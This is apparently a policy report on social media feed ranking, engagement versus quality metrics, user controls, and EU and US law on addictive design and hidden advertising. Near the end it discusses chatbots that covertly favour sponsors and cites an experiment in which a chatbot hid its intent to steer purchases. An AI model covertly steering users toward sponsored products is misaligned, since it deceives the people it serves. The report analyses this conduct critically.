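In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Reported content fell by 1.4% and presses of "Not interested" fell by 2.6%. The paper describes the changes as both percentages and percentage points, but only percentages make sense for sessions. The fall in complaints is much better evidence that users benefited than the rise in sessions is. Someone who feels unable to stay away from an app could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return.

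### Scoring quality

A quality score rates the post itself, so it is the same for every viewer. Human raters can assign it, or a model can learn to imitate them, and the company then gives the score its own weight in the ranking. YouTube, for example, pays people to judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading or intolerant, and uses a model to extend their judgements to the rest of the site. After YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

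Another measure of quality, called bridging, is whether a post appeals to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side, with less bullying and more respectful language.

Even when a company surveys its users about quality, somebody has to decide what quality means. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try different wordings until it finds "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

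### Reordering posts with language models

Quality scores used to need a separate classifier for each kind of post, but a language model can judge almost any quality that someone can describe. Language models also let outsiders test a ranking without the platform's help. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) describes an experiment with a browser extension that intercepted X posts before they reached the user's screen, sent them to the researchers' server for scoring, and displayed them in a new order. Ten days of seeing less partisan hostility narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale.

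The largest test of this kind is the one that Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two versions moved up compassionate or well-reasoned posts, and one of these also moved down insults and outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. Another showed liberals and conservatives taking unexpected positions, and the last added news from reliable sources. Averaged over all five, the results were:

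| Outcome | Effect compared with normal feeds |
|---|---|
| Partisan hostility | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Quality of experience reported by users | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |

The experiment found a small effect on hostility, only just distinguishable from chance, and no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. With ten main outcomes, there would be up to a 40% chance of at least one such positive result even if the new rankings did nothing. But the hostility result agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues, which makes a real effect more likely.

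People's experience got worse mainly in the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both added posts from unfamiliar accounts, which Stray and colleagues suggest may have displaced posts people valued. The version that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage looks like the best of the five versions, because it reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations without a detectable loss of enjoyment.

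Stray and colleagues take the increase on X as evidence that a healthier feed needn't reduce engagement. They may be right, but the extension worked only in desktop browsers, so the increase may partly reflect people using X more on their computers and less on their phones.

### Controls that change the feed

Users can also correct a ranking themselves, if the controls work. Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's with automated accounts. They trained an account to like cooking videos, then made copies with the same viewing history and had each copy treat the next 200 videos differently:

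| What the account did with cooking videos | Cooking videos in its feed |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

TikTok's "Not interested" button made cooking videos about as common as they are in a new account's feed. In repeated tests with cooking, fitness and sports betting, it reduced the topic more than skipping videos did in 10 of 15 runs. But TikTok puts the button in the share menu or behind a long press on the video, where many people will never find it.

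The effect can also wear off. When accounts started watching a topic again, it returned in 11 of 15 runs if they had only skipped it before, and in five if they had pressed the button. TikTok can reasonably take renewed viewing as renewed interest, but someone trying to avoid betting videos can then undo a considered decision in a weak moment.

Some controls do less than they seem to. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) found that 94% of the people surveyed knew about YouTube's "Dislike" button, while almost 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. In tests, "Not interested" removed more unwanted recommendations than "Dislike". According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, pressing "Not interested" on Instagram removes a post's author from a user's recommendations altogether, but the system only "will attempt to demote" similar posts.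 Someone who presses it on a diet video may therefore still see diet videos from other authors.

Other controls don't change the ranking. Hiding like counts changes how a post looks, and a time limit ends a session without changing what appears in the next one. Such controls can still help, as the time limits in the 2020 phone experiment did, but the sleep reminders on the Chinese video app kept people up later.

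Most platforms at the workshop said that a few per cent of users at most use any of these controls. When Meta let people choose to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. Making a control easier to find can increase its use, and one platform achieved a tenfold increase this way. Even if only a few users press a button, their responses can improve everyone's feed. Facebook used such responses to train a model to predict dislikes, and adding the model's predictions to the ranking reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%.

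Newer tools let people describe in words what they want to see. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, a user can write a post beginning "Dear Algo" and ask for more basketball or fewer spoilers. Other people can repost the request to try it on their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). Social Media Today reports that the request lasts for up to three days, so it suits a passing interest, such as a playoff game, better than a lasting decision, such as giving up gambling. Instagram's "Your Algorithm", introduced in December 2025, shows people the interests the system has inferred and lets them edit the list. An experimental tool described in *The Ranking Effect* (2025) reorders posts by any of 78 values, such as wisdom or usefulness.

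Copied accounts would also be a good way to test these tools, with only one account in each pair making the request. Better control won't necessarily reduce use. The full title of Android Central's *'Dear Algo,' Threads made it easy for me to control my feed's algorithm* ends with the writer admitting, "I can't stop scrolling".

### Losing 2% today to keep more users later

Suppose a million people use an app for 50 minutes a day, and 70% of them are still using it six months later. A new ranking reduces use by 2%, to 49 minutes, but raises six-month retention by 1%, to 70.7%. If the same rates apply in every later six months, the original million people's total use develops like this:

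| Time since the change | Old ranking, million minutes a day | New ranking, million minutes a day | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50.0 | 49.0 | −2% |
| 6 months | 35.0 | 34.6 | −1% |
| 12 months | 24.5 | 24.5 | None |
| 18 months | 17.2 | 17.3 | +1% |

The new ranking would fail a two-week A/B test, and also a six-month test that measured only total use. It would come out ahead in an 18-month test, but the company would not yet have made up for the viewing it lost earlier. That would take about three years if people drop out at a steady rate.

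Ranking for quality can reduce engagement at first but increase it over time. YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos in 2015. According to an account cited by Cunningham and colleagues, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. Facebook did the opposite, removing some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

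The average also doesn't show who gains. Suppose 10,000 of the million users had been watching late into the night, and the new ranking saves each of them 40 minutes a day. They account for 40% of the lost viewing, while everyone else gives up about 36 seconds a day. If those 10,000 would have kept using the app anyway, the company loses a lot of viewing and gains no retention from the people it has helped most. Even a ten-year test of retention would miss harm to people who don't use the app, such as the victim of a false rumour.

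### Why companies turn down changes that help users

A company may therefore have the right evidence and still refuse to change how it ranks its feed. If Meta's advertising revenue fell in proportion to the time users spent on its apps, a 2% drop in that time would have cost it about $1.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Managers would have to accept that loss for a later gain that might not arrive, while competitors tried to attract users during the time they had freed up.

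Companies often lack evidence that a new ranking would benefit them in the long run. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that a platform may run thousands of short A/B tests a year, but that most platforms run no holdback tests longer than a quarter. Employees' targets, and sometimes their bonuses, depend on engagement, so a team that proposed the new ranking could miss its target long before anyone saw the benefit. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* also notes that teams often have short-run engagement targets. It adds that ranking by engagement raises long-run retention compared with a chronological feed, so companies have good reason to keep engagement in the formula.

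Satisfaction is also harder to measure than viewing. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations, a company would need about 39,000 survey answers in each group. If 2% of people answered, it would have to show the survey to nearly two million people per group. According to Facebook's internal documents, such measures are often too noisy to guide everyday decisions.

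Companies sometimes accept lower engagement. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but it kept the change because it thought people would get more value from what they watched. In 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts. YouTube also has a commercial reason to demote borderline videos. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside them, so when people watch them YouTube can lose the chance to show an advertisement on something else.

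## How the law treats addictive design and hidden selling

A platform that gives up viewing time to improve its feed may lose that time to competitors, unless a law makes them do the same. No law yet requires platforms to do this for adult users. The European Union can fine the largest platforms for mishandling the risks of their feeds, California restricts personalised feeds for children, and American juries have begun to award damages for harmful design. Hidden advertising has been illegal for much longer, but most of the rules against it predate chatbots that recommend products.

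### Europe's cases against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the risks their services create, including those from recommender systems, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks effectively. They must also offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling. The DSA doesn't ban infinite scroll or ranking by watch time, but a platform breaches Article 34 if it fails to assess the harm properly, and Article 35 if it does too little to reduce it.

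In February 2026, the European Commission objected that TikTok's assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission considered TikTok's time-management tools too easy to dismiss and thought its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. It wants TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless".

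On 6 November, the European Commission issued further preliminary findings, which concerned TikTok's recommendations. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with a type of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even if the videos are about sadness or body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists, deliberately choosing videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules. One clip of what somebody eats in a day may be harmless, but officials argue that hundreds of similar clips can damage a vulnerable viewer's mental health.

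Officials said TikTok's efforts to vary the feed were ineffective, refreshing it helped only briefly, and the "Not interested" option stopped working after a while. They want TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of signals such as viewing time. This would be a much bigger change than adding a break, because at most a few per cent of users use the controls. For everyone else, TikTok would probably have to use surveys to predict what they would say they want, as YouTube does.

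Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's risk report gives little idea of whether its safeguards work. TikTok rated the risks of online engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its evidence for the lower rating included removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But TikTok's measures against repetition apply to videos that don't break the rules, so counting removals can't show whether someone still gets a long run of permitted videos about dieting.

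A holdback test could show this, and TikTok appears to have run one. According to a Bloomberg report cited by Martin, an internal TikTok review found that the company had excluded about 10% of users from changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of those users was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who killed himself in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Comparing the whole group with other users could show how far the changes reduced repetition, and perhaps whether they reduced harm, though Nasca's case can't establish that they would have saved him.

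Neither set of findings is final. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and respond in writing. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) reports that TikTok disputes the November findings.

### An off switch for addictive features

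The Commission has also proposed two new laws. The KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, according to Martin. Much would depend on the word "solely". If one post scores 1.39 on predicted engagement and another scores 1.20, a platform could add a satisfaction score worth at most 0.05. Engagement would no longer be the only signal, but the child would still see the posts in the same order.

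The Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November, would also cover adults. Article 17 would require businesses to let users turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily streaks and some interactions with AI. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

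Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law protects such decisions from unfair influence, so a company could break the law by manipulating someone into watching for another hour, even if she bought nothing.

*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) criticises the proposal for leaving users to protect themselves. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action wanted these features to be opt-in. People who answer consultations are not typical consumers, but Meta's experience with hiding like counts suggests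 that the default matters a lot. People may care more about autoplay than about like counts, but an off switch would probably still affect far fewer of them than a change of default.

The Commission estimates that the proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. This estimate, about €30 for each person in the EU, covers much more than addictive design. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, so they are unlikely to apply before 2028.

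### California's limits on feeds for minors

California's Senate Bill 976 (SB 976) restricts "addictive feeds" for people under 18. These feeds select posts using a person's past behaviour. *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the main provisions. A platform needs a parent's verified consent before giving a minor such a feed. It must also limit the feed to an hour a day unless a parent changes the setting, and let parents make an unpersonalised feed the default. Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law.

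TikTok already sets a 60-minute default for under-18s, so the requirement for parental consent is probably the bigger change. Courts have blocked other parts of SB 976, including limits on notifications at certain hours, a default that hides like counts, and a requirement to publish how many minors use a service. From January 2027, platforms must also check whether their Californian users are adults.

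TikTok, Meta and Google sued in November 2025. TikTok argued that its feed was its own editorial speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused to block the disputed provisions while the case continued, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. TikTok has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, but the provisions apply in the meantime.

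Davila accepted that removing harmful posts can express a platform's values, but he called a personalised feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*). A platform shows someone cat videos because its software predicts that she will watch them, not because the platform values them.

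This describes the predictions well, but not the weights, which someone at the company must choose. Choosing them may still not be speech, because wanting people to watch more is hardly a message. A company that ranked posts partly by civility or accuracy could more plausibly claim to be expressing a view. If other courts adopt Davila's reasoning, governments may be freer to restrict ranking by engagement than ranking by quality.

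### Suing over design

Americans who say social media harmed them face another legal obstacle. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs therefore sue over features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations, which they describe as the company's own product design.

In March 2026, juries in two states found against Meta within two days of each other. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) reports that a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling child exploitation. A California jury then found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded $6 million. By early August, a New Mexico court had issued another order against Meta, reported at $567 million.

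On 10 August, the Ninth Circuit denied an appeal by Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok, which had claimed immunity under Section 230, so thousands of lawsuits can proceed, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims. Later that month, 29 state attorneys general went to trial against Meta in California, alleging that it intentionally designed addictive systems despite knowing the risks. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*, cites projections that the company could face claims of more than $1 trillion. Meta's market value was around $1.5 trillion at the time.

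Techdirt argues that plaintiffs can't really separate design from content, because nobody would become addicted to Instagram's endless scroll if every video showed paint drying. It quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who calls the line between design choices and publishing decisions "illusory". Techdirt also warns of the risk to small websites, since showing the newest post first on a forum is a design choice too.

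The paint-drying example shows that a feature needs appealing content to do harm, but it doesn't rule out the feature having an effect. In an A/B test, both groups could get the same videos, with autoplay turned off for one group. Any difference in viewing or lost sleep would then be an effect of autoplay. Notifications would be almost as easy to test.

The distinction is weakest for recommender systems, because changing the ranking changes which posts people see. Even so, a platform could show one group forty dieting videos in a row and another group the same forty over a month. That would isolate the effect of repetition, which is the Commission's main concern in the TikTok case. It is harder to predict whether an American court would treat repetition as design or publishing.

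### Proving that a feature caused harm

Evidence that a feature harms people on average may not be enough to show that it harmed one plaintiff. Suppose 10 in every 100 teenagers would become depressed without a feature and 13 would with it. The feature causes three of the 13 cases, or 23%. Without further evidence, any one of those 13 would more likely than not have become depressed anyway. The chance that the feature caused a particular case reaches 50% only if the feature doubles the rate.

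A plaintiff can strengthen her case with evidence about herself, such as when she began losing sleep or how she felt during a month without the app. Juries also hear evidence about what the company knew. But an outsider will rarely know what the plaintiff would have been like with autoplay turned off.

A state could use the same figures to bring a stronger lawsuit. Three extra cases per 100 would mean 30,000 among a million teenagers, and the state wouldn't need to identify those teenagers to show harm to the public. It would still need good evidence of the three extra cases, which the phone-use experiments can't provide because they tested whole apps on adults.

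### Hidden advertising and subscription traps

Rules on selling apply to adults as well as children. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers any business that targets consumers in the EU, wherever it is based. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices, including undisclosed payment for editorial content that promotes a product or for a higher ranking in search results. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the directive as a general safety net, designed before the attention economy, influencer marketing and in-app purchases.

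In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In its largest recent case over manipulative design, the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime, its subscription service, without their clear consent and deliberately making it difficult to cancel. Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each. Amazon must also offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel it.

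The Digital Services Act already bans manipulative interfaces, but only on online platforms. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban to every business with an online interface, and an annex would list ten practices that are always illegal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, gives pre-ticked extras and false claims of low stock as examples. The proposal would also stop free trials from becoming paid subscriptions unless the customer actively agreed.

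An investigator can check for most of these tricks by going through the screens and counting the steps needed to cancel. Favouritism in a chatbot's advice is harder to find, because the answer changes with the conversation and each sentence may be true.

### A chatbot that favours its sponsor

If a chatbot recommends a sponsor's coat on its operator's instructions and doesn't mention the payment, existing rules on hidden advertising would probably apply in both the EU and the United States. Regulators would have to prove that the undisclosed information was likely to affect the shopper's decision, but not that the coat was bad. The law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy likewise applies the EU directive's rules on misleading reviews and ratings to AI-driven search results.

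The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulation, but sets a much higher threshold. The ban has applied since February 2025 and covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The system must have the aim or effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to make a choice they otherwise wouldn't have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

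The e-book shop experiment shows how hard this requirement is to meet. The chatbot that hid its intent probably changed some people's decisions, but a poor choice of e-book wastes only about $7. The same techniques could cause significant harm if they led someone to take out a ruinous loan. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator might argue that millions of small losses add up, but that would be hard to prove.

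The Digital Fairness Act deals with sponsored agents more directly. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that Article 26 would cover software that can make contracts for consumers, including a shop's own assistant. Users could choose to confirm every purchase, confirm only some, or let the agent buy freely. But if the agent's provider was paid for proposing a contract, or had a conflict of interest with the seller, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for confirmation, whatever the user had chosen.

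| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Would it reach a chatbot that secretly favours a sponsor? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Probably, as hidden advertising |
| US ban on deceptive practices | In force | Probably, as deception |
| DSA rules on advertisements and interfaces | In force | Unclear, because a chatbot may not count as an online platform |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | In force | Only if significant harm is caused or likely |
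| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | Proposed | Possibly, if its wording counts as part of the interface |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposed | Yes, if it can make purchases |

A chatbot that only gave advice would apparently fall outside Article 26, even if the user followed a link and bought a coat a minute later. The general rules on hidden advertising would still apply.

Disclosure may also satisfy a rule without protecting the shopper much. In the e-book experiment, labels and a warning had at most a modest effect on how many people chose sponsored books. Article 26 would do more by requiring an agent to stop and ask, but it wouldn't require the agent to describe the unsponsored coats fairly.

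Disclosure rules would also be hard to apply to a chatbot that favoured shopping in general because its developer had kept whichever versions earned the most. No sponsor would have paid for a particular recommendation, so there might be nothing to disclose. A regulator could still argue that the advice was misleading, but would probably need the company's test results to prove it.

### Fines and evidence

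The damages awarded so far are small compared with what the companies earn. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta took in $375 million from advertising about every fourteen hours, and $6 million about every thirteen minutes. But 2,000 awards of $6 million each would cost $12 billion.

European fines can be much larger. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Meta's annual revenue would be about $258 billion, so a fine of 6% would be about $15.5 billion. If obeying the law cost Meta 2% of its advertising revenue, or about $5 billion a year, and Meta cared only about money, it would obey only if it put the chance of the maximum fine at more than about one in three each year. The real incentive to obey is probably stronger, because regulators can also order changes and bad publicity can hurt the company.

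Investigations take time, however. The Commission's officials told Martin that they had spent two and a half years developing their methods for investigating platforms. X changed its ranking weights several times between August and November 2026. By the time a regulator objects to a particular formula, the company may have already replaced it. This is a good reason to limit measurable outcomes, such as how often a feed shows long runs of similar videos.

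Companies still hold most of the evidence on those outcomes. The Commission obtained internal TikTok documents and data, and lawsuits can make others public, but neither gives the public regular reports of A/B test results. Even access to public data is in dispute. Slaughter and May notes that the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's treatment of researchers in October 2025.

The Commission keeps some of its methods secret too, so that platforms can't design their feeds to pass its tests. This is sensible, but it means outside researchers can't fully check the evidence against TikTok either.
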